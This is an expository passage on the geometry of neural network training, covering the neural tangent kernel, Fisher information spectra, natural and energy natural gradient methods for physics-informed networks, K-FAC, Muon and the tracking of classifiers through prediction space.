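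Each eigenvalue therefore describes both how sensitive the outputs are to one direction in weight space and how fast gradient descent corrects one pattern of errors. The link also saves computation, because for 100 examples K has only 10,000 entries, however many weights the network has.

However, the shared spectrum depends on the weights, not just on the function they compute. The ReLU weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but the traces of F and K both differ by a factor of about 5,000 between them, so gradient descent learns at very different speeds from the two settings.

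### The infinite-width limit

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that K becomes predictable in very wide networks. Take a network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ s(wᵢx),

and draw every weight from a standard bell curve. Its kernel for two inputs x and x′ is the average over neurons of

s(wᵢx)s(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² xx′ s′(wᵢx)s′(wᵢx′).

By the law of large numbers, this average approaches a fixed value as m grows, whatever the random draw.

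The kernel also barely changes during training. With 10,000 neurons, the derivative of the output with respect to a typical weight is about 0.01. If 10,000 weights each move by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. These moves are enough to fit a typical target, but they change each neuron's term in the kernel by only about 1%.

Jacot and colleagues prove both facts for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations, as the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In this limit, the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, f(w₀) + J(w − w₀), so the function set can be replaced by a flat space that touches it at the starting function. The corners and mergers of the earlier cases no longer matter, because the weights don't move far enough to reach them. Marchetti and colleagues call this approach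 complementary to their own work on curved function sets of finite dimension.

If the network starts at the zero function and K is invertible, its final prediction for a new input x′ is k(x′)K⁻¹y, where k(x′) is the row of kernel values between x′ and the training inputs. This is called kernel regression. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that fully trained ReLU networks make the same predictions as kernel regression when they are wide enough. For distinct inputs of equal length, Jacot and colleagues prove that K is invertible in the infinite-width limit if the activation is not a polynomial. With a polynomial activation, the network's functions all lie in a finite-dimensional space, so K has no inverse once there are too many training examples.

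For a ReLU network in which only the incoming weights of a single hidden layer train, the limiting kernel for two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ is cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π). Its value is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.482 for inputs 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart. The kernel matrix for two inputs at this last angle has eigenvalues 0.982 and 0.018, so the network takes about 54 times as long to learn the difference between their targets as to learn the average.

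Jacot and colleagues found a similar imbalance on 512 images of handwritten digits. The three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, and the first belonged to a pattern that was nearly the same for every image. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting function only along the second pattern. In the infinite-width limit, the predictions should move to the target in a straight line, and the wider networks deviated less from that line. The narrower ones converged faster, which the paper attributes to growth of their kernel during training.

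### The Fisher eigenvalues of a random network

*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* calculates the typical size of the Fisher eigenvalues before training, when the weights are random. For networks with hidden layers of width M, the average eigenvalue is proportional to 1/M and the largest to M. A network ten times wider has about 100 times as many weights, so the sum of its eigenvalues is about ten times larger, and so is the largest one. A few eigenvalues therefore keep a fixed share of the total as width grows, and nearly all the others are close to zero.

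*Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) identifies the directions that belong to the large eigenvalues. Each output has one such direction, which is the average over inputs of that output's gradient with respect to the weights. In a random network with ReLU activations or bias terms, the gradients for different inputs tend to point in similar directions, so they don't cancel in the average. Moving the weights along this average changes the output on most inputs at once. This matches the nearly constant pattern that Jacot and colleagues found for digits. Subtracting each output's mean over the examples removes these large eigenvalues.

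The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate of gradient descent, so the highest usable rate falls in proportion to 1/M. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, training diverged above the predicted limit on both artificial data and handwritten digits. The near-zero eigenvalues are one reason practical versions of the natural gradient need damping.

The eigenvalues depend on width because of how the weights are scaled. If we divide each layer's inputs by √M and start with larger weights to compensate, as Jacot and colleagues do, the functions stay the same but the eigenvalues no longer depend on width. They are still unbalanced, because the ratio of the largest kernel eigenvalue to the average one grows in proportion to the number of examples.

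For classifiers, the Fisher metric changes during training even when the Jacobian is fixed, because the Fisher matrix also contains the softmax matrix, which changes with the predictions. Karakida and colleagues trained classifiers of width 2,000 on 100 artificial examples with two classes. The largest eigenvalue of the L2 pullback on the logits stayed constant, as the theory predicts, while the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue fell towards zero as the predictions became certain.

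### A solution near every random network

*Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random Network* (Amari, 2020) gives an elementary explanation of why the weights need to move so little. Suppose the random hidden layer is fixed and only the p output weights are trained, starting from a random vector of length about 1. There is one training example, every hidden neuron outputs 1 or −1 on it, and the prediction must rise by 1. The smallest change that achieves this moves each weight by 1/p, so the weight vector moves a distance of √p · (1/p) = 1/√p. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by 0.0001 and the whole vector by 0.01.

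With n examples, only n directions in weight space affect the predictions. Amari compares the starting weights to a random point on a sphere in p dimensions. Such a point's coordinate along any given direction is typically about 1/√p, so its projection onto the n important directions has length about √(n/p), or 0.1 for 100 examples and 10,000 neurons. The weights that fit any bounded list of targets also have short projections, so a small change to the starting weights is enough to fit the targets. The components in the remaining p − n directions, which account for almost all of the random vector's length, can stay the same.

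Amari notes that the argument fails once n exceeds roughly √p, which is only 100 examples for 10,000 neurons. "Any target function" here means any list of target values on the training examples, so the network could still be wrong on other inputs.

The solution is close to the initial weights in Euclidean distance but not in Fisher distance. In this linear model, the change in weights δ must satisfy Jδ = −r, so its squared Fisher length δᵀFδ is the sum of the squared residuals divided by N, which is the initial mean squared error. Widening the network doesn't reduce this length, but it does let a smaller change in the weights produce the same change in the predictions.

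### Conditions for fast natural gradient descent

Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, give two conditions under which the natural gradient fits all the training examples quickly. K must be invertible at the start, which requires at least as many weights as examples. The Jacobian must also change little within the region that training may cross. If C measures the allowed change and is below ½, each step of size η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)² multiplies the loss by at most 1 − η. For C = 0.1 the limit is about 0.66, and five steps of that size reduce the loss to less than 0.5% of its starting value. In the infinite-width limit, a single step is enough.

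The first condition means the weights can move the predictions in any direction, so the projection in the natural gradient removes nothing. The second condition keeps this true for finite steps. Finite steps caused the overshooting in the earlier examples.

Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer meet both conditions with high probability if they are wide enough. The width their proof requires grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so it needs at least 10,000 times as many neurons for ten times as much data. The required width is far beyond that of practical networks, but the bound may be loose. In an experiment on two classes of handwritten digits, natural gradient steps in a network of width 6,000 closely matched direct steps in the space of outputs.

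The exact Fisher matrix is too large to use in practice. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (Karakida and Osawa, 2020) examines which approximations preserve the speed of convergence. An approximation G does so if JG⁻¹Jᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which the paper calls the isotropic condition, because every pattern of residuals then shrinks at the same rate.

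| Approximation | What it keeps | Equal rates in very wide networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal | A block for each layer | Yes |
| K-FAC | Each layer's block, as a product of two smaller matrices | Yes, for one output and linearly independent inputs |
| Unit-wise | A block for each neuron | Yes, under similar conditions |
| Block tri-diagonal | Blocks for each layer and for neighbouring layers | Not guaranteed with 2, 5, 8, … layers |
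| Diagonal | A number for each weight | No |

The block-diagonal version works because each layer of a very wide network has enough weights to correct every residual by itself. With L layers, the corrections add up to L times the intended one, and dividing the learning rate by L fixes this. Keeping more of the matrix can make training fail. When Karakida and Osawa used the tri-diagonal version with almost no damping, training succeeded with four layers but diverged with five. In their experiments, the diagonal version made convergence rates more even than gradient descent did, but never equal.

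### Finite networks change their kernel

The network abx shows when the fixed-kernel account applies. With one training example at x = 1, its kernel is the single number a² + b². Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and

(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)².

If a = b = 0.1 at the start and the target slope is 1, training raises the kernel from 0.02 to 2. If a = 10 and b = 0 at the start, the kernel rises only from 100 to 100.02, which researchers call lazy training. Large starting weights can therefore keep a kernel nearly constant even when the network is not very wide.

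The two kinds of training can also find different functions. In an earlier example, two copies of this network with small starting weights reached the sparse slopes (0.01, 0.995). If each copy started with a = 10 and b = 0, they would end near (0.4, 0.8), like a model with one weight per input.

Width doesn't always make training lazy. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes another way to scale wide networks, in which the weights must move substantially and training is no longer linear. If we divide the sum over neurons by m instead of √m, each derivative in a network with 10,000 neurons is about 0.0001, so 10,000 weights must each move by about 1 to change the output by 1.

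*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) measured how the kernel changes in ordinary networks. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs and computed its kernel on batches of 100 images, which, with ten classes, gave matrices of 1,000 rows. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the average and largest eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold.

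The growth was very uneven. The effective rank, which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, fell to less than 10% of its initial value. The top 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues grew to make up more than 70% of the total. The kernel also became more similar to a matrix that records which images share a label, so the patterns the network learned fastest became the ones that separate the classes.

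Baratin and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary ones to test the effect of harder examples. The kernel aligned with the labels of the ordinary digits faster and more strongly than with the random ones. In VGG19 trained with many random labels, the effective rank fell while test accuracy improved, then rose again when the network began to memorise those labels. A fixed kernel can't explain any of these changes. A lower learning rate left the effective rank about three times as high, so the amount of change also depends on how one trains the network.

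St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the contrast between lazy training and learning features may be too simple. As networks get wider, the change in each hidden neuron's activity vanishes, but they find that the combined change does not. If 10,000 activities each change by 0.01, the vector of activities moves by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Jacot and colleagues had already pointed out this collective effect. The kernel can stay constant despite this effect because it averages over neurons, so the effect doesn't explain the hundredfold growth in VGG19.

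Another problem is that an infinitely wide network's kernel stops distinguishing between new inputs as the network gets deeper, so the predictions no longer depend usefully on those inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the predictions stay informative if the depth and the stopping time grow suitably with the number of examples.

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the fixed-kernel approach "intentionally suppresses feature learning". Its bounds on the error for new data instead use the Jacobian after training, and depend on whether a few directions capture most of that Jacobian. The low effective rank in VGG19 suggests a few directions can do so in practice.

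### Does faster fitting harm generalization?

Jacot and colleagues suggest stopping training early, because patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. The natural gradient fits every pattern at the same speed, so stopping early no longer keeps the network from fitting the noisier ones.

In the linear model with inputs (0.707, ±0.071), suppose the true function depends only on the first coordinate and equals 1 on both inputs, but noise changes the targets to 1.1 and 0.9. The correct answer for the new input (0.707, 0.707) is then 1, but a perfect fit to the noisy targets has both weights equal to 1.41 and predicts 2. Starting from zero weights, gradient flow predicts 1.04 at time 5, because it learns the difference between the targets slowly. Natural gradient flow has almost completely fitted that difference by then and predicts 1.99. If the difference is signal rather than noise,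 the correct answer is 2, and gradient flow has the large error.

Without early stopping, gradient descent and natural gradient descent can end at the same function. Karakida and Osawa show that this happens in the infinite-width limit if the Fisher matrix is an average over the training inputs, because both methods change the weights only by combinations of the rows of J, and only one such combination fits the data. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound on error on new data for natural gradient descent as earlier work had proved for gradient descent. Approximate Fisher matrices lead to different functions, but these were about equally accurate in Karakida and Osawa's tests on digits and photographs.

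The final functions also differ if the Fisher matrix averages over all possible inputs instead of the training inputs. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the natural gradient then finds the perfect fit with the smallest mean squared change in output over all inputs. This limits the damage from noisy labels, since fitting the noise changes other predictions as little as possible. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) analyses this case and finds that the natural gradient can do better when labels are noisy, the model is misspecified or the signal lies along weak features, while gradient descent does better in the opposite cases. The paper suggests interpolating between the two methods.

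These results assume fixed features. When a network learns features, its large eigenvalues can come to match the task, as in VGG19, and the natural gradient might then cancel a useful preference. Baratin and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained with stochastic gradient descent. *Geometry of learning dynamics* (2026) reports that the natural gradient converged faster than gradient descent and reached a lower loss on held-out data, but only for one type of associative memory, a model that stores and recalls patterns.

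## Physics-informed networks and the choice of metric for training

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns a function that satisfies a differential equation, such as one for the shape of a loaded string or the flow of a fluid. It doesn't output probabilities, so Chentsov's theorem is no reason to prefer the Fisher metric. The L2 metric can be used, but it is poorly suited to training PINNs. Some of the most accurate methods instead derive their metric from the differential equation.

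### A Poisson problem

The one-dimensional Poisson equation is −u″ = f. It describes, for example, the sag u(x) of a stretched string under a load f(x). Suppose the string runs from 0 to π, with u = 0 at both ends, and f = sin x + sin 10x. Differentiating sin 10x twice multiplies it by −100, so the solution is u* = sin x + 0.01 sin 10x.

PINN training computes the network's derivatives at sample points and lowers the mean square of the residual u″ + f, the amount by which the network violates the equation. It doesn't use u*. If the network isn't automatically zero at the ends, the loss needs a second term for the boundary, with a weight that the user chooses.

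The model u = a sin x + b sin 10x shows why this is hard. Its residual is (1 − a) sin x + (1 − 100b) sin 10x. Each sine has mean square ½, so

loss = ½(1 − a)² + ½(1 − 100b)².

From a = b = 0, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 100), although the solution lies in the direction (1, 0.01). A learning rate above 0.0002 makes b diverge. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a takes about 46,000 steps to get within 1% of its target.

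### From a direction in function space to a step in the weights

In *Position*, Müller and Zeinhofer (2024) recommend choosing an optimisation method for functions and then translating it to the weights in three steps.

An inner product ⟨v, v′⟩ on functions determines the direction of steepest descent for the loss at a function u. This direction is the function d such that, for every v, the loss changes at rate −⟨d, v⟩ as u moves along v.

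The next step is to find which changes in the function the weights can produce. To first order, a small change δ in the weights changes the function by Jδ = Σ δᵢψᵢ. The ψᵢ are the columns of the Jacobian J. Each is a function of x, and their linear combinations form the tangent space.

Finally, choose δ so that Jδ fits d as closely as possible, by minimising ½‖d − Jδ‖². Expanding the square gives ½δᵀGδ − ⟨d, Jδ⟩ plus a constant, where G is the Gram matrix, with entries ⟨ψᵢ, ψⱼ⟩. By the definition of d and the chain rule, −⟨d, Jδ⟩ is gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the loss in the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives Gδ = −g, so

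δ = −G⁺g.

This is the natural gradient step, and G is the pullback of the chosen metric. The direction d no longer appears in the formula, so there is no need to compute it.

Müller and Zeinhofer then prove that a step of size η changes the function by ηΠd plus an error at most proportional to η²‖δ‖², where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space under the chosen inner product. Van Oostrum and colleagues' projection result covered the direction of the natural gradient. The error term explains the earlier overshooting, because δ can be very large where the Jacobian is small.

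### A metric taken from the equation

Müller and Zeinhofer (2023), in *Achieving High Accuracy with PINNs via Energy Natural Gradient Descent*, propose a metric they call the energy metric, which is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the function. For the Poisson problem, the squared length of a change v in this metric is twice the mean of (v″)². The table compares three metrics at a = b = 0. The last column assumes a learning rate that corrects b in one step.

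| What the metric measures | G | Direction of the step in (a, b) | Steps until a is within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of v (L2) | diag(½, ½) | (1, 100) | 46,000 |
| Slopes of v | diag(½, 50) | (1, 1) | 460 |
| Second derivatives of v (energy) | diag(1, 10,000) | (1, 0.01) | 1 |

The L2 metric gives the same direction as plain gradient descent, because the two sines have equal L2 length. The energy metric gives a direction that points straight at the solution. Müller and Zeinhofer prove that the same holds for every quadratic loss, up to projection onto the tangent space. The energy inner product of the error u − u* with any v is twice the mean of (u″ + f)v″, which depends on the load f but not on the unknown solution u*.

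The metric depends on how one turns the equation into a loss. The deep Ritz method finds the same solution by minimising the string's energy, the mean of ½(u′)² − fu. The second derivative of this energy measures a change in u by its slope. At a = b = 0, the energy's gradient is (−½, −½), and dividing the negative gradient by the second derivative, diag(½, 50), again gives the step (1, 0.01).

The two losses have different minimisers when the network can't represent the solution. Suppose the network is c(sin x + sin 10x), with a single weight c. Minimising the residual loss gives c ≈ 0.010 and minimising the Ritz loss gives c ≈ 0.020, while the closest function in L2 has c ≈ 0.505. With c = 0.010, the root-mean-square error in u is 0.70, barely below the 0.71 of the zero function, whereas the best possible is 0.50. The energy metric makes the chosen loss easier to minimise, but a small loss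 doesn't guarantee a small error in u.

For nonlinear equations, the energy metric can change from one function to another. If the equation is −u″ + u³ = f, the squared length of v in the Ritz version is E[(v′)² + 3u²v²]. The residual loss for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow isn't convex, so its second derivative may not define a metric. For these equations, Müller and Zeinhofer's 2024 paper uses the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces the residual with its linear approximation before squaring it.

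### Accuracy compared with standard optimisers

In the work that Müller and Zeinhofer reviewed in 2023, PINNs trained with standard optimisers rarely achieved a relative L2 error below 10⁻³. Adjusting the weights of the loss terms or the choice of sample points helped, but not enough to get below 10⁻⁴. In their own experiments, energy natural gradient descent with a search for the best step size gave errors several orders of magnitude smaller than gradient descent, Adam (the most common optimiser in deep learning) or BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients. It did so even when the other methods had much more computing time. It also did far better than natural gradients based on Sobolev metrics, which compare functions and their derivatives without reference to the equation.

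In the 2024 paper, gradient descent and Adam stalled on a two-dimensional Poisson problem. Newton's method in the weights did much better, and the energy natural gradient was several orders of magnitude more accurate than Newton's method.

Both of the better methods use curvature, but Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's full Hessian in the weights. This Hessian is the sum of G and a second term, which is the curvature of the parametrization map multiplied by the slope of the loss in function space. Far from a solution, the second term can dominate. For the network abx with target slope 1, for example, a full Newton step from a = b = 0.1 takes both weights to about −0.002, very close to the saddle at the origin. The natural gradient step goes the other way, towards larger weights, although a full step would overshoot.

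Müller and Zeinhofer cite two approaches other than the energy metric that reached errors of about 10⁻⁸. One adds neurons one at a time and is practical only for networks with one hidden layer. The other trains a second network to find where the first violates the equation. For linear equations, Müller and Zeinhofer show that this approach amounts to a damped Newton method in function space.

### The Fisher metric as one choice among several

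If we choose the Fisher metric as the inner product, the same derivation gives Amari's natural gradient. Quantum chemistry provides a case where the Fisher and L2 metrics agree. A wavefunction ψ describes a set of electrons, and its square is a probability density. If ψ is real and normalised, the score of ψ² for weight i is 2ψᵢ/ψ, so the Fisher matrix has entries

∫ ψ² · (2ψᵢ/ψ)(2ψⱼ/ψ) dx = 4 ∫ ψᵢψⱼ dx.

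This is four times the L2 Gram matrix. Taking square roots also placed the family of coins on a circle. Müller and Zeinhofer derive the standard training method for neural wavefunctions as L2 gradient descent in function space. By 2024, these networks could handle about 100 electrons, though a single experiment could take 10,000 hours of GPU time.

In *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, Müller and Montúfar (2022) define a natural gradient for any metric and call the Fisher version the most traditional special case. They stress that one problem can have several natural gradients, because there may be more than one reasonable choice of metric and of the space it measures. In reinforcement learning, for example, Kakade applied Fisher metrics to an agent's action probabilities in each state, while Morimura and colleagues applied one to the joint frequencies of states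 and actions.

For a classifier, too, "use the curvature of the loss" is an incomplete instruction, because the curvature depends on whether we treat the logits or the probabilities as the network's functions. With the logits, the second derivative of the usual loss is the softmax matrix, and the energy method is the Fisher natural gradient. With the probabilities, the second derivative of −log p for the correct label is 1/p², and the energy method produces the empirical Fisher, with all its problems.

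Marchetti and colleagues contrast the study of function sets with information geometry, and even Müller and Zeinhofer warn that Fisher methods from supervised learning don't carry over directly to deterministic functions. The two geometries are still easy to relate algebraically. If we treat f as a measurement of −u″ with unit noise, the Fisher matrix is half the energy Gram matrix, and the factor of one half only changes the learning rate. But the noise is fictitious, and the choice to measure −u″ rather than u comes from the differential equation, not from Chentsov's theorem.

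### The cost of the Gram matrix

With P weights, G has P² entries and solving for the step takes about P³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million weights. Guzmán-Cordero, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Energy Natural Gradient Descent through Woodbury, Momentum, and Randomization*, avoid this by working with the N sample points in a batch. If r is the column of residuals and J now holds their derivatives with respect to the weights, then

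(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀr = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r.

The two sides agree because (JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI). The matrix JJᵀ + λI has only N rows, so computing the step takes about N²P operations. For N = 1,000 and a million weights, this is 10¹² operations, a million times fewer than with JᵀJ + λI, and the step is the same apart from rounding.

With damping λ, a full step removes, to first order, a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of each error pattern, where μ is the pattern's eigenvalue in JJᵀ. The earlier linear model had eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the step removes 99% of the first pattern and 50% of the second. Damping brings back some of the uneven learning that the natural gradient removes, but it also makes the steps smaller and safer.

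Nouy and Somacal (2026), in *Natural gradient descent with momentum*, list two alternatives. One ignores all directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold, and the other raises those eigenvalues to the threshold. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, an exact inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000. With a threshold of 0.01, ignoring the direction multiplies the gradient by 0 and raising the eigenvalue multiplies it by 100, while adding 0.01 to every eigenvalue multiplies it by 91. Nouy and Somacal prefer raising the small eigenvalues, because training can still explore those directions and the large eigenvalues stay exact.

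Guzmán-Cordero and colleagues also adapted SPRING, a momentum method from quantum chemistry. Ordinary damping pulls each step towards zero, whereas SPRING pulls it towards a fraction of the previous step. Their methods reached the same L2 error as the original energy natural gradient up to 75 times faster. They also tried approximating JJᵀ from a smaller number of random combinations of all its columns, but this helped mainly early in training on low-dimensional problems. The approximation could leave out little because the number of patterns with eigenvalues well above λ was only slightly smaller than the batch size.

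*Block-Sparse Gauss-Newton Optimization of Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by exploiting the many zero blocks that appear in the matrix when separate small networks cover different parts of the domain.

### Learning shapes

A network can also represent a surface as the set of points where its output is zero. Designers may want the surface to pass through a given wire frame and have zero mean curvature, like a soap film. Curvature involves second derivatives, so the loss is badly conditioned for the same reason as in the Poisson problem.

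King, Berzins and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning*, gave three optimisers 20 minutes each on two soap-film surfaces. Adam completed about 17,000 iterations, L-BFGS (a version of BFGS that needs less memory) about 9,000 and Gauss–Newton about 8,000. Gauss–Newton reached the lowest loss and the smallest errors despite completing the fewest iterations. L-BFGS became unstable on one of the two surfaces. King and colleagues point out that it relies on past gradients, which become outdated because the surface and its sample points move during training.

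On two standard scanned shapes, Gauss–Newton produced surfaces of similar quality from 20–30% of the data. The hardest task was to design a jet engine bracket with constraints on its position, connections, curvature and connectedness. Adam stalled before it found a usable shape. Capping the extreme curvature values let Adam find a roughly acceptable one, but Gauss–Newton did better both with and without the cap.

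These networks are small, and a few thousand weights are often enough. That favours Gauss–Newton, because the cost of the matrix is modest.

### Momentum in function space

Ordinary momentum adds a fraction of the previous weight change to the next one. But the same weight change can affect the function differently once the Jacobian has changed. Nouy and Somacal therefore take the previous change in the function and project it onto the current tangent space. A version that needs less computation reuses the previous weight change. They prove that the difference between the two versions is at most proportional to the bending of the parametrization map and to the square of the previous step.

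They tested these methods on networks with about ten hidden neurons:

| Task | Result compared with the plain natural gradient |
|---|---|
| Predicting a chaotic time series | Less than half the iterations and half the time |
| Separating two interleaved classes | About half the iterations, 20% less time |
| Linear advection–diffusion equation | About half the iterations and half the time |
| Nonlinear reaction–diffusion equation | Faster with basic momentum |

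Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction, was less reliable. On the nonlinear equation, it diverged or gave no benefit until Nouy and Somacal weakened it by a quarter.

The halving may be partly due to overly small step sizes. The experiments capped the learning rate at 0.1 and set the basic momentum to 0.5. At that momentum, each gradient contributes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times its usual amount in total, so a higher learning rate without momentum might have produced much of the same gain.

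### Singular value descent

Standard networks usually have far more weights than there are examples in a batch. *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser designed for this case. The optimiser, whose name is short for singular value descent, changes the weights by −ηM⁺R, where R is the column of residuals and each row of M contains the derivatives of one example's residual with respect to the weights. If some weight change brings every residual to zero to first order, the full step with η = 1 is the smallest such change. Sven also discards directions with very small singular values, which serves the same purpose as damping.

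If the residual is the prediction error, this is the L2 natural gradient with the batch as the input distribution. But by default, Sven uses each example's loss as its residual, so the rows of M are the gradients that make up the empirical Fisher. With more weights than examples and no discarded directions, using the loss usually only rescales the step. With fewer weights than examples, it gives extra influence to examples with large losses, and the method no longer matches the natural gradient. Bright-Thonney and colleagues found that the choice of residual made little difference in their experiments.

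They compared Sven with up to 14 other optimisers on polynomial regression (673 weights), handwritten digits (27,562 weights) and a small language model trained on Shakespeare (about 826,000 weights). Sven matched or beat most of them but was never clearly the best. On the language model, where they had the resources to test only a few other optimisers, it matched AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It performed poorly on CIFAR-10 photographs with an 18-layer network, for reasons they don't understand, and on the larger language model GPT-2-small, for which they hadn't tuned it. The evidence for using Sven at scale is weak so far.

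### K-FAC and Muon

Bright-Thonney and colleagues say Adam is still the dominant optimiser in deep learning. It rescales each weight's update separately, so it ignores the interactions between weights that G encodes. K-FAC and Muon account for some of these interactions while keeping the computation manageable.

K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix by ignoring interactions between layers and simplifying each layer's block. On a single training example, the gradient of a weight is the product of the input a that it multiplies and the gradient s at the neuron it feeds. Each entry in the layer's Fisher block is the average over examples of a product of two such gradients, such as a²s². K-FAC instead multiplies the average of the a-terms by the average of the s-terms. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each.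 The approximation is exact if the a-terms and s-terms are uncorrelated, and can be poor otherwise. If a² is 1 and s² is 9 for half the examples, and a² is 9 and s² is 1 for the rest, the true average is 9 but K-FAC uses 5 × 5 = 25.

In 2024, Müller and Zeinhofer described K-FAC as the state of the art for neural wavefunctions. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Bright-Thonney and colleagues estimated that it requires two to three times as much computation as gradient descent, and found it too unstable to tune on handwritten digits. For PINNs, Guzmán-Cordero and colleagues object that K-FAC needs a separate derivation for each architecture and equation, and recommend SPRING instead.

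Muon, which gives all singular values of a layer's update the same size, has a different geometric basis. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) explains it as steepest descent under the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input. Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix is diag(3, 0.1), and the update may change the layer's output by at most η for any input of length 1. Neither diagonal entry of the update can exceed η in size, so the greatest reduction in loss comes from −η · diag(1, 1). For general matrices, Muon approximates the corresponding update from a running average of gradients, using a few matrix multiplications known as Newton–Schulz iterations.

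The spectral norm measures how much a single layer's function changes at the worst possible input, whereas the L2 and Fisher metrics measure how much the whole network's output changes on average over the data. The spectral norm also doesn't come from an inner product. If it did, ‖A + B‖² + ‖A − B‖² would equal 2‖A‖² + 2‖B‖² for all matrices A and B, but for A = diag(1, 0) and B = diag(0, 1) the two sides are 2 and 4. Muon therefore has no Gram matrix and isn't a natural gradient method in the sense used here.

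In the Poisson example, if a and b are on the diagonal of a weight matrix, Muon with steps of size 0.01 and no momentum corrects b in one step and a in 100. Gradient descent takes about 46,000 steps, and the energy metric takes one. Muon ignores the hundredfold difference in the gradients, which helps, but it also ignores the curvature that would show how far each weight needs to move.

According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), researchers scaled Muon up to large language models in 2025, mainly by shrinking the weights slightly at each step, adjusting the size of the updates and distributing the computation. The reasons for its success are still disputed. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) tries to explain why it outperforms Adam. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) examines where its update goes wrong, and cites *Muon is not that special* (2026). According to that paper's subtitle,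 random or inverted singular values work just as well. If that holds up, the spectral norm can't be the main reason Muon works.

*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* finds that Muon's best learning rate still shifts with network width. It reports a more stable rate and a lower loss when the weights are constrained as well as the updates. Other researchers are trying to restore the missing curvature, and *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) cites two such proposals from 2026, including Newton-Muon.

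## Thousands of image classifiers followed through training

An optimiser uses a metric to choose its next step. Researchers can also use a metric to track training, by measuring how far apart two networks are at each stage. If the metric depends only on the networks' outputs, it can compare architectures whose weights do not correspond.

### Three random starts

In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained one convolutional network from three random starts on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. After each pass through the data (an epoch), they saved the weights and the predicted probabilities on a fixed batch of other images. They then drew two maps, one from the Euclidean distances between weights and one from the L2 distances between predictions.

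The three networks started far apart on the weight map and moved further apart. They started at almost the same point on the function map, followed almost the same path, and separated only late in training. All three fit the training images perfectly and classified about half of the new images correctly.

Benjamin and colleagues also tracked the ratio of function distance to weight distance, or how much the function changed for a given change in the weights. The ratio was high early in training, then fell, and levelled off at about epoch 60, when the test error stopped improving. The networks were still moving in both spaces at that point. For most of training, the function tended to move least in the epochs when the weights moved furthest. Without batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's activity) or weight decay, the trends looked somewhat different, but the ratio still changed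 during training.

### Prediction space

Three runs of one architecture can't show whether the shared path is general. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) followed thousands of networks through training, using distances based on the Fisher metric.

They worked in prediction space, where a point is a list of predicted probabilities for a fixed set of images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, and each image's probabilities must sum to one, so the space has 50,000 × 9 = 450,000 dimensions. Two points serve as landmarks: "ignorance", which gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image, and "truth", which gives the correct class a probability of 1.

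The overlap between two predictions p and q on one image is Σ √(p_c q_c), summed over the classes c. It is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if no class has nonzero probability in both. The Bhattacharyya distance between two networks is the average of −log(overlap) over the images. The overlap between ignorance and truth is √0.1 on every image, so the distance between them is ½ log 10 ≈ 1.15. The distance from any network to the truth is half its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.

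The logarithm matters because there are so many images. The overlap of two networks' joint predictions is the product of their overlaps on single images. If one pair of networks has an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the product is about 10⁻²¹⁸. For a pair with an overlap of 0.5 on each image, it is even smaller. A distance that uses the product directly, such as the Hellinger distance, treats the networks in both pairs as completely different. The Bhattacharyya distance per image is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second.

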